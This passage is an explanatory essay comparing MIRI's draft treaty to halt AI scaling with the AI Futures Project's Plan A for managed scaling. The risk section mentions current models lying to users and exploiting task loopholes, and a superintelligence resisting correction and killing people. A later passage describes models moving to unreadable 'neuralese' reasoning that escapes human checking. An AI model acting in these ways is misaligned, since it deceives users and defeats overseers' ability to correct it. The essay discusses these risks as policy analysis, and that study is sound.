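# Could an international agreement prevent superintelligence? Halting AI scaling, managing it, and weighing risk against political feasibility

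## What an agreement would have to prevent

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying. Some research groups want states, above all the United States and China, to agree on limits that would stop anyone from building it before they know how to do so safely. The strictest of the leading draft agreements is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit.

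Scher and colleagues distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains. AGI would probably come first, and an AGI that could do AI research might lead to superintelligence soon afterwards, so they want progress to stop before that kind of AGI exists. An agreement to prevent superintelligence may therefore have to forbid work that falls well short of it.

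### What makes AI more capable

Developers make AI systems more capable by using more computing power and by finding better methods.

The computing power goes mainly into training, when software adjusts the billions of numbers (the weights) that determine how a model behaves. Engineers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, and the first was OpenAI's GPT-4. Scaling means training with more and more compute, and it has improved models for so long that researchers speak of scaling laws. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that over a decade of evidence supports these laws. He expects another year or two of the trend to produce what he calls "a country of geniuses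 in a datacenter".

Better methods, or algorithmic progress, give the same capability for less compute, so capability can keep rising under a fixed limit on compute. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a formula in which effective compute equals software times physical compute. In its illustration, one FLOP with the software of 2025 might be worth ten with the software of 2020. If states had capped every training run at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2020 and kept the cap perfectly, then on those numbers the largest legal run in 2025 would match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the 2020 software.

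The inputs may not be independent, though, because finding better methods requires experiments that run on chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) included this link in a model of AI progress and concluded that growth in the length of task an AI agent can complete must be proportional to growth in compute. If they are right, a limit on chips would slow both inputs. But they call their experimental evidence limited, and their model rules out by assumption a runaway driven by software alone.

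Many advocates of an agreement most fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and find better training methods. Those methods produce more capable systems from the same chips, and these systems then do the next round of research faster. They could also improve chip designs, but new chips still have to be manufactured, so software would probably improve first. Scher and colleagues think this process could yield substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. On a Lawfare podcast, he described the group's earlier scenario, "AI 2027", in which companies automate AI research in 2027 and set off such an explosion. However, Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that even with millions of automated researchers, limits on how much of the work can run in parallel could delay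 an explosion.

### Why chips are the usual handle

Advanced chips are well suited to inspection because inspectors can find and count them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. China has its own designer, Huawei, and its own manufacturer, SMIC, as Scott Alexander notes in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The US and Chinese governments have power or strong influence over nearly all of these firms, and together they could order the firms to sell only to licensed buyers.

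Chips already in use are harder to control, but most of them sit in data centres that are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as entire power plants produce. Inspectors could find many of the rest through sales records. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. This is a forecast by the group that proposes the deal.

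A rule about chips would also leave most people unaffected. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so governments could monitor those without restricting home computers or taking away the AI that people already use.

Algorithms are far harder for inspectors to track, because a researcher can copy a method in seconds or remember it and use it at a new employer. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. To control algorithms, a government would have to police what researchers publish and tell each other. One commenter asked for this after the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, its proposal to let AI grow at a monitored pace. Kokotajlo replied that such limits on speech would probably hurt the public's ability to assess AI risks, though he was open to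 them if there were political will.

Leaving algorithms unrestricted also creates a problem, because better methods gradually make chip controls less effective. Training that takes a city-sized data centre today may one day need only the hardware of a university department. At that point, Alexander argues, anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers, and states that distrust each other could no longer rely on a deal. Both the MIRI draft and Plan A therefore include measures to slow research as well as control hardware.

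### The argument about risk

The argument for preventing superintelligence starts from the fact that an automatic training process, not a programmer, sets an AI model's weights. No one can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or adjust the weights by hand to give it a particular aim. Scher and colleagues point out that current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although developers try to stop them. People can still correct or switch off these models. A superintelligence whose goals left out human survival might resist correction, and it would be better than its overseers at planning, persuasion and every other cognitive task. It might kill people to keep them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else, and humanity would have no second attempt. MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman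 AI with present methods, but Scher and colleagues rest their proposal on the weaker premise that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, assuming someone develops AI that outperforms humans at every task.

People who find this unconvincing disagree with different parts of the argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that the dangers are serious but argues that the risk isn't fixed. He thinks it depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their models, whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, and how societies govern them. Others regard AI as a normal technology, doubt that anything so dramatic is coming, and think AI's contribution to its own improvement may stall. On that view, an agreement would delay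 useful inventions without removing any danger. One reader of Astral Codex Ten added that it would also weaken the best tool people have against problems such as falling productivity. Alexander, who supports Plan A, concedes that he is "wrong about everything" if AI is on course only for a few clever inventions in the 2040s.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful practice can make the risk acceptable. The objection is fair for superintelligence, because nobody has a record of careful practice with it. It is weaker for today's models, where Zvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems.

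Someone who rejects the argument about misaligned goals can still want limits. Scher and colleagues mention war, mass unemployment and the misuse of AI by malicious actors. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders worry humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far enough ahead of human understanding.

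### A ban, a delay or a slower pace

An agreement to "prevent" superintelligence could have one of three aims. It could ban superintelligence permanently, delay it until someone has shown that it would be safe, or allow development to continue under rules that limit how quickly it advances.

Few of the people drafting detailed plans propose a permanent ban. The exception is a domestic US bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

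The leading research groups, including MIRI, want to delay superintelligence, not ban it permanently. Article I of MIRI's draft agreement prohibits states from developing or deploying superintelligence, but the title includes the word "premature". Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until people have developed proper safeguards and put them in place, which they think could take decades. MIRI would use some of that time to research how to design superhuman minds safely.

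Plan A has the same aim but a shorter schedule. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that sets out the plan, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about what to do during the delay. MIRI would halt the advance of general AI, while the AI Futures Project would let capability rise under joint supervision to about the level of the most gifted humans, then use those systems to work on the safety problem.

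The companies want the pace of development controlled. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period, possibly 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Those limits would loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman have not settled where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

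What an agreement requires depends on its aim. A permanent ban has to hold indefinitely, even as better methods make it easier to break. A delay has to hold only until the safety research is done, but the parties need a test for when it may end, and they have to accept each other's word or evidence that a system has passed. Controlling the pace requires a shared measure of capability, and does not by itself prevent superintelligence, because a developer who passes every checkpoint will still eventually build it.

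### Where AI stands in late 2026

Within ten days in November 2026, the three big American developers released new flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) collects the companies' own test results, including Fable 5.2's score of 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, which tests how well a model operates a computer. On Epoch AI's independent index, which combines many tests, the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason through a problem before answering. Models without that ability have gained 6 points a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) dates a sharp acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026.

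The most startling claim, reported by Zvi in *AI #196*, is that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is one commentator's account of a very recent result.

Today's AI is not superintelligence. OpenAI announced the beginning of an "AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported, but it was describing its own product. How much AI research AI can already do matters more for an agreement. By June 2026, Amodei wrote, AI models were producing most of the code at major AI companies. In his November essay, which Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises, he judged that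 AI cannot yet build its successor without people but may be able to in the near future. In *AI #195*, Zvi thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not.

Lawmaking is slow by comparison. Amodei observes that Congress can take several years to act, and a treaty needs at least two governments. Scher and colleagues think waiting also makes an agreement harder to verify, because chips spread and new suppliers enter the market. So even someone who thinks superintelligence is ten years away has reason to want negotiations to start early.

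Amodei nonetheless calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Those two claims need separate evidence. One question is whether an agreement would keep everyone from building superintelligence for as long as the parties intended. Another is whether governments could agree to it and then keep it. It is also unclear whose judgement should count on each question, since someone who has worked only on neural networks or only on arms control may not know both how much capability a cap on compute would hold back and how Beijing negotiates.

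## The case for an agreement that halts scaling

People who want a halt think no agreement can prevent superintelligence if it lets AI systems keep getting more capable. Their most detailed proposal is the draft agreement that MIRI published on 18 November 2025. It has fifteen articles. The drafters explain their choices and compare most articles with older agreements, many on nuclear or chemical weapons.

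### Why the line has to come early

Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, and nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limiting computing power, although they would prefer to limit what models can do.

They want a low limit because setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. If the limit is too low, people lose some useful AI, but governments can raise it later. If it is too high, a developer could train a system that nobody can contain, and lowering the limit afterwards would not help.

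Waiting would also make an agreement harder to enforce. As long as existing models are fairly harmless, governments only have to police the training of new ones. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to police how people use it, which is much harder to check.

Scher and colleagues also plan for a halt that could last decades because of uncertainty. Experts disagree about how hard alignment is, that is, making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they think it might not be enough. Governments could end a long halt early if alignment turned out to be easier than they feared.

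*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit MIRI later chose, with safety regulation starting at 10²¹. Miotti's treaty would have required states to ban the possession and use of any system above the limit, including GPT-4, whereas MIRI's draft lets people keep the models they have. It would also have let researchers keep looking for more efficient methods, which MIRI's draft restricts. States would instead meet in Geneva every year to review the limit, on the expectation that such methods would allow dangerous systems to be built with less compute. Miotti left the choice of enforcing agency to later negotiations, while MIRI's draft specifies who would enforce the rules.

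### A coalition led by two governments

A country that stopped alone would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft agreement therefore has the United States and China lead a coalition that other states join over time. Members could buy and use AI chips under supervision, and would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders.

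The two governments make up an Executive Council, which sets policy and the budget and acts only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council tracks chips, coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the technical rules. Its director-general can change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a broader council of fifteen states that would decide most questions by majority vote. The newer design asks Washington and Beijing to give up less control, but it weakens challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. A majority could order one under the earlier version, whereas the newer one requires the Council to agree by consensus,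 so either government could block an inspection on its own territory. To make up for this, the newer design relies on the two countries' intelligence services and requires the Technical Body to give both governments everything it learns.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates signing a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement to the one for its nuclear technology. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the inspection agency.

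### Bringing the chips into declared data centres

The draft measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a common Nvidia AI chip. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a data centre that its government has declared to the Technical Body. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and bring them under monitoring. After that, they would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

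Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and admit inspectors, while the owner of a small cluster might have to send it to a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. The chips could keep running existing AI models, and inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. If inspectors could not check this, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Connecting the chips with slow cables would be a fairly simple safeguard, because with present methods training needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does.

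The treaty's deadline looks too short even by the drafters' own schedule. Under an appendix by Scher and colleagues, authorities would reach clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, while the smallest covered clusters could take two years. Most chips are in the large clusters, so the delay would leave relatively few outside the system. But a state could follow this schedule and still violate the treaty by missing its deadline.

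Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The Council could also cap yearly chip production, so that no country could stockpile them, leave the agreement and race ahead.

### The training limit

Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the training run in advance and let the Technical Body's staff examine the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the Technical Body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. States would have to prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

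The agreement sets a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of models that existed before it. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot take those models back, but the drafters think governments can stop people from making large changes to them.

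The Technical Body could make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving cars. Some of this work could exceed the main limit under supervision, unless the United States or China objected.

The drafters set the main limit below what developers were already using in 2025, partly to leave room for better methods. The largest training runs that year used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 500 times the limit. But the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues count as near the state of the art in August 2025, used only three times the limit. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, developers who stayed within the limit could match the largest 2025 runs in almost six years, and DeepSeek-V3 in only one. The limit could therefore be out of date soon after states adopted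 it, unless they also slowed research into better methods.

### What 16 chips can do

The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so it matters what someone could train on such a cluster. The time a training run takes is its total FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the software uses.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with the less precise 8-bit numbers that some developers now use. If the software achieves half the 16-bit speed, 16 chips perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

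| Size of run (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Time at 10¹⁵ per chip | Time at 2 × 10¹⁵ per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins | 14 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ | Limit on further training of older models | 145 days | 72 days |
| 10²⁴ | Limit on training new models | 4 years | 2 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Roughly the largest runs of 2025 | 1,980 years | 990 years |

The draft forbids training runs 500 times smaller than the largest of 2025, and the 16-chip rule matches that limit fairly closely. If the only aim were to stop people from repeating the largest runs, governments could safely ignore much bigger clusters, as the bottom row shows. Scher and colleagues, who use the faster speed, call a two-year run "somewhat impractical". They accept that people could reach the monitored band in secret within about a week.

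The training limit determines how large a cluster governments can leave unmonitored. If the limit were 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they could leave about 8,000 H100s unmonitored and a forbidden run would still take two to four years. At 2025 prices those chips would cost around $250 million, whereas 16 cost about $500,000. MIRI compares a 16-chip cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find data centres of 10,000 chips easily, but expect the search to become difficult below 100 chips. A lower limit protects better against a danger of unknown size, but it requires inspectors to find smaller clusters, which are harder to detect.

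The limit on older models is weaker than the limit on new ones. On the drafters' assumptions, someone with 16 unmonitored chips and a downloaded model could pass 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. Limited memory would rule out the very largest models, but a ten-week run is practical. The Technical Body could cut the cluster size to eight H100s, which the book had described as clearly safe, but that would only increase the time to about twenty weeks.

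One reader of a MIRI post on the thresholds argued that the drafters should start from what governments can enforce. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough to build superintelligence, a single H100 could do it in 27 hours. No inspection system could prevent that, so a sensible plan should not depend on preventing it. The draft already makes some allowance for enforcement, since the drafters set the threshold at 16 chips partly because they doubted that governments could enforce a lower one.

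### Restricting research

The draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, better AI chips and better ways to make those chips. It also restricts research on training a model across many separate sites. Without that rule, someone could buy dozens of 16-chip clusters, keep them in different buildings and use them as one large machine.

The Technical Body would decide which of this work is "controlled", meaning researchers could continue it under monitoring, and which is "banned". Nobody in a member state could fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

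The Technical Body would also keep a list of approved training methods, and developers in the monitored band could use only those. Scher and colleagues point out that the list would help with enforcement too, because inspectors who found an unlisted method would have evidence of forbidden research.

The drafters say that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but that they see no alternative. Their main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen discovers it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The comparison is also imperfect, because bomb designs have few civilian uses, while a better method for training medical models may also improve chatbots. The Technical Body would have to rule on many such cases, and the draft gives little guidance on how to decide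 them.

### Force, amendment and withdrawal

The draft allows a member to take "protective action" if it has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, or is breaking the main rules on training, chips or research to that end. Except in an emergency, the member should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory. Other members promise not to retaliate.

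Scher and colleagues note that states already behave this way. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet program to wreck Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Scher and colleagues write the threat into their treaty because they think it deters better when everyone knows about it.

These precedents involve strong states attacking a weaker one, but the same article would also apply between the two leading members, the United States and China. Each would have to accept a strike by the other on one of its data centres without treating it as aggression. The Executive Council reviews every protective action afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so either government could presumably block a finding against itself.

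Only the Council can amend the agreement, again by consensus. Other members may suggest changes, and the Council must hold a review conference every three years. Neither the United States nor China could relax the rules alone, but either could block a permanent tightening.

The agreement has no end date. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and first surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face protective action if it tried to build superintelligence. The drafters could not readily find a past treaty with exit terms this demanding, and they concede that much of the difficulty remains. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The drafters mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but leave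 them out of the draft. Without such a measure, it is hard to see what would make a superpower give up its chips before withdrawing.

### What it would cost, and when it would work

The drafters acknowledge the agreement's drawbacks. People would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and AI companies and financial markets would lose money. Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to gather chips in a few places and track researchers.

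On that last point, Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps ten people or fewer would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. If it is decades away, the new powers over researchers would begin long before the danger they guard against. The reply also doesn't answer people who think these powers would outlast the emergency. Scher and colleagues propose to limit the powers through narrow legal authority, transparency and oversight by several countries.

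The drafters also believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but may not be if they wait. It works by controlling large training runs, and developers were already finding ways to improve results by giving a finished model more computing power while it works on a problem. In August 2025 the drafters thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to help build superintelligence. Models now write most of the code at the major AI companies. If they are also doing a substantial share of AI research, the drafters' argument implies that states would have to control how people use them, but the draft was mainly designed to control training.

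The other caveat is that governments do not yet want such an agreement. MIRI answers in its May 2026 summary that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or near miss. It also describes a gradual route. The United States and China might first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then share information about their most powerful systems, and only then negotiate limits on training while jointly testing ways to verify them.

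The two caveats conflict, because a gradual route would take time and the plan becomes less reliable as time passes. States that took this route would probably eventually need a stricter agreement than the one MIRI has drafted.

### Safety research and the way out

Advocates of managed scaling, who want capabilities to keep rising at a limited pace, object that a halt would slow the research it is supposed to make time for. Safety researchers need computing power, money and talented colleagues as well as time, and they learn from experiments on capable models. More capable AI systems could also do some of the research. If alignment would take ten years under good conditions, a ban that removed those conditions could stretch it to thirty, and the agreement would have to last that whole time.

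Scher and colleagues argue against relying on AI to solve alignment. Early human-level systems may not be good enough to solve it quickly, and developers who build better ones take on more of the danger they are trying to avoid. The early systems might also be misaligned, and people would then have to get honest work from machines that do not share their aims. They concede that the approach might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. Their argument is strongest against handing the whole problem to AI, and much weaker against letting researchers study somewhat stronger models under close guard.

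The draft does allow exceptions for such studies. If a team showed that an experiment needed a larger training run, the Technical Body could approve it, provided neither Washington nor Beijing objected. Supporters of a halt think that is enough, since both governments would want the safety work to succeed. But many ideas in alignment are new ways of training a model, and nobody could test one above 10²² FLOP without the Technical Body's approval. That would probably slow a field that often learns by trying things on large models, even if the Technical Body granted exceptions readily.

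Critics also complain that the draft does not make clear when the restrictions would end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting them, including several years of success in alignment research, wide agreement among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. They also want a single, internationally monitored project to be ready to resume development. But they give no test for whether researchers have met these conditions. Miotti's treaty was no more precise, since it let the agency lift the moratorium once the agency had "compelling evidence" that it could build such systems safely.

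Supporters of a halt answer the charge that it would be permanent by saying that the people running the agreement will know far more than anyone does today, and can reopen development when researchers bring them a convincing case. This answer is reasonable, and it brings the two sides closer together, because a governing body that approves larger models one at a time would be managing the growth of AI much as critics of a halt propose. The two sides would still disagree about what the body should accept as proof. Many advocates of managed scaling would let development continue if people could control a system whose goals they did not trust, while MIRI would want strong evidence that the goals were safe. The draft leaves that judgement to the United States and China, and because both must consent, either could keep the halt in place after the other was satisfied.

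## The case for an agreement that lets scaling continue

Supporters of managed scaling also want to delay superintelligence, but they doubt that governments could maintain a halt for the decades MIRI has in mind. They would let AI improve slowly and use the better systems for safety work. The most detailed version of their case is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. It tells a story set from 2027 to 2040, with supplements on how each part would work.

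The AI Futures Project calls its proposal "the least bad plan we currently know of" and offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, the American government makes good decisions by assumption, while other governments behave as the project thinks they really would, including cheating when it benefits them. The story can help people judge whether the plan would work if the American government wanted it, but it isn't evidence that the government will want it.

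Plan A postpones superintelligence by ten years but does not rule it out. Its authors believe that people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* says the deal would instead ban runaway intelligence explosions. Anyone who wants superintelligence never to exist would therefore consider Plan A a failure even if it went exactly to schedule.

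### The danger of going too slowly

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, explains the schedule in his Astral Codex Ten post. He thinks the biggest danger of going slowly is that the deal will fall apart before anyone has made use of it. The nuclear treaties START and New START together lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If governments did nothing for fifty years, he expects they would end up back in the race.

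Cheating also gets easier over time, because a hidden project can keep working while methods improve. Alexander adds that AI might protect people from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He hardly worries about those over five years, but he thinks that over many decades they would outweigh the danger from AI.

These considerations favour finishing within a decade or two, but they don't show that alignment can be solved in that time. Plan A fits the safety research into the time a deal might last, whereas MIRI asks governments to maintain the deal for as long as the research takes. If alignment needs fifty years, both plans could fail, but Plan A would do so by building something dangerous before alignment is solved.

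### Counting chips and stopping for six months

Plan A begins much like MIRI's agreement, with the United States and China bringing nearly all AI chips into data centres that both sides inspect. Monitoring equipment would let each government see what the other's chips were doing. Alexander thinks this equipment could be ready in one to two years.

Until the equipment is ready, neither government can verify a limit on the pace of training. In the story, the two countries therefore make a crude deal in a hurry and stop large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029. A complete stop is easier to check than a slowdown, because inspectors can rely on declarations and site visits and don't need access to the computers. For those six months, Plan A looks much like a halt. But Alexander allows more than six months for the equipment, so somebody would have to start building it well before the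 deal.

One author thinks the deal has very good prospects if it begins, as in the story, about a year before AI can take over all the coding at an AI company, and better prospects still if it begins earlier. If governments wait until an intelligence explosion is under way, covert projects become much more worrying. AI models can't yet replace the programmers, but the share of code they already write suggests that 2029 may be late.

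### Publishing the research

When training resumes, companies would have to make nearly all frontier AI research public, including the methods, code and experiments, under a proposed policy called total research transparency. They would keep the model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items private.

The plan separates data centres that develop models from data centres that only run them. Companies would train models and do experiments on shared research campuses. They would still own their machines, but American and Chinese auditors would make sure the companies logged everything. Members of the public could buy computing time on a campus and study the newest models with the same access as the companies' researchers.

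The other data centres would serve customers, using only approved models. Most everyday use could stay private, at least with models somewhat behind the frontier. Operators would have to keep records when customers used AI to design robots or chipmaking equipment, or for research relevant to engineered pandemics. AI systems that do AI research would have to run on the research campuses, under the tightest controls.

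To prevent theft of a model, the campuses would send out only about one megabyte of data per second. People would bid for that capacity, and a copy of everything sent would go into a free public database. Alexander writes that stealing a model over such a connection would take decades, but a thief with the whole connection could copy a two-terabyte model (a trillion weights at two bytes each) in about 23 days. Only a model several hundred times larger would take decades. The bidding and the public database may be better protection, since the thief would have to outbid everyone else and then hide the weights in data that anyone could examine.

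The authors compared this system with three more secretive ones.

| System | Who sees the research | Share of new methods likely to leak | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public | 67% | Allowed |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors in a guarded area, who release edited reports | 47% | Allowed |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send messages out | 14% | Allowed |
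| Shutdown | Nobody, as large-scale research stops | None, as there are no new methods | Forbidden |

The percentages are very rough guesses, and the authors say they are not security experts. But they knowingly chose the system that leaks most, because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. If research stayed secret, officials deciding whether a model was safe could consult only people who had seen the evidence, most of whom would work for the company seeking approval. If the company had to publish, academics and rival companies could check its case for mistakes, and many more alignment researchers could work on the newest models.

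Publication would also remove some of the reward for taking risks. Many current models reason in ordinary language before they answer, so people can check the reasoning for signs of trouble. A company might get better results by letting a model reason in a form that nobody can read (called neuralese). Each company now has a reason to work on this in case a competitor develops it first. If everyone had to publish, a company that switched to neuralese would give up a safety measure for an advantage that its competitors would have at once.

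Openness also has drawbacks. A company might avoid testing its models for bad behaviour if it could not keep the results private. The authors expect the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the rule, since it would give the companies' methods to competitors and to China.

MIRI's draft takes the opposite approach and would forbid people to publish the most dangerous research. Some readers of Plan A wanted similar secrecy, with Chinese officials inside American laboratories and American officials inside Chinese ones. Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, pointed out that if someone discovered a very cheap way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it and either could use it in secret. Keeping the method from the public would not prevent this, and these are the two governments best able to hide such a project.

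### More chips, slower methods

Under Plan A, companies could use far more computing power each year, but governments would hold back improvements in methods. The US and Chinese governments would decide which new methods to allow. They would also set a ceiling on how capable AI could be, and raise it together at the same rate. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would still train the models and sell access to them worldwide.

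The authors prefer to gain capability from more chips rather than from better methods, because methods spread to covert projects and chips do not. Suppose top-expert AI needs 100 times the effective compute of an existing model. If companies get there with chips alone, a covert project also needs 100 times as many chips as the existing model did. If better methods supply a factor of ten and leak, the covert project needs only ten times as many. Larger models of a familiar kind may also be safer because, Alexander thinks, present alignment techniques might mostly work on AI at the level of top human experts if it is similar enough to today's AI.

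It may be hard to let the number of chips grow and still hold back better methods. Researchers need chips to find them, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model, so every increase in computing power would also make better methods easier to find. Regulators would have to control which experiments people ran on the research campuses, and do so on a growing scale, while people outside the companies could also buy computing time there.

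A commenter from Lightcone, an organisation whose staff helped produce the scenario, would instead let methods keep improving and have governments heavily restrict the supply of chips, which the commenter thinks would often gain 15 to 30 years. One of Plan A's authors concedes that limits on chips would be easier to enforce than the plan's limits on methods. Some critics also fear what would happen to a huge stock of chips if the deal collapsed. The choice to limit methods rather than chips is therefore one of the least settled parts of the plan, even among people who worked on it.

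### Limits on chips and robots

The plan also caps growth in countries' total production of chips and robots at fourfold a year, which still allows a thousandfold increase in five years. In 2032 the United States could have up to 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. The story has only about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the American allowance alone would be 25 times that. Demand for robots would push the price of a permit for one to about $200,000.

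An agreement about AI would cover robots because they could upset the balance of power. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they started equal, the American economy would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years, and China would have good reason to fear it. Governments would also confine the fastest-growing industries to special zones that all parties could monitor, so that nobody could secretly turn medical technology into a weapon.

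One reviewer who largely endorses Plan A expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has. The reviewer would leave robots out of the first deal and return to them a year or two later. That seems sensible, since the cap would have little effect in the early years.

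Growth on this scale could also help hold the deal together. In the story, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and governments use part of the gains to pay every citizen a yearly dividend. Breaking the deal would put these gains at risk, whereas a country under a halt might hope to get richer by breaking it. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people must avoid the risks if they want the benefits.

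This argument depends heavily on the forecast. In the story, the American economy grows by just over 80% a year from 2033, while the same reviewer expects 30 to 60%. The authors acknowledge that mainstream economists expect growth of about 3% to continue. At that rate the economy would be only a third larger after ten years, and a government would lose much less by leaving the deal. Slow growth might also mean that AI had turned out weaker than the authors expect, and the danger would then probably be smaller too.

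### From 2035 to superintelligence

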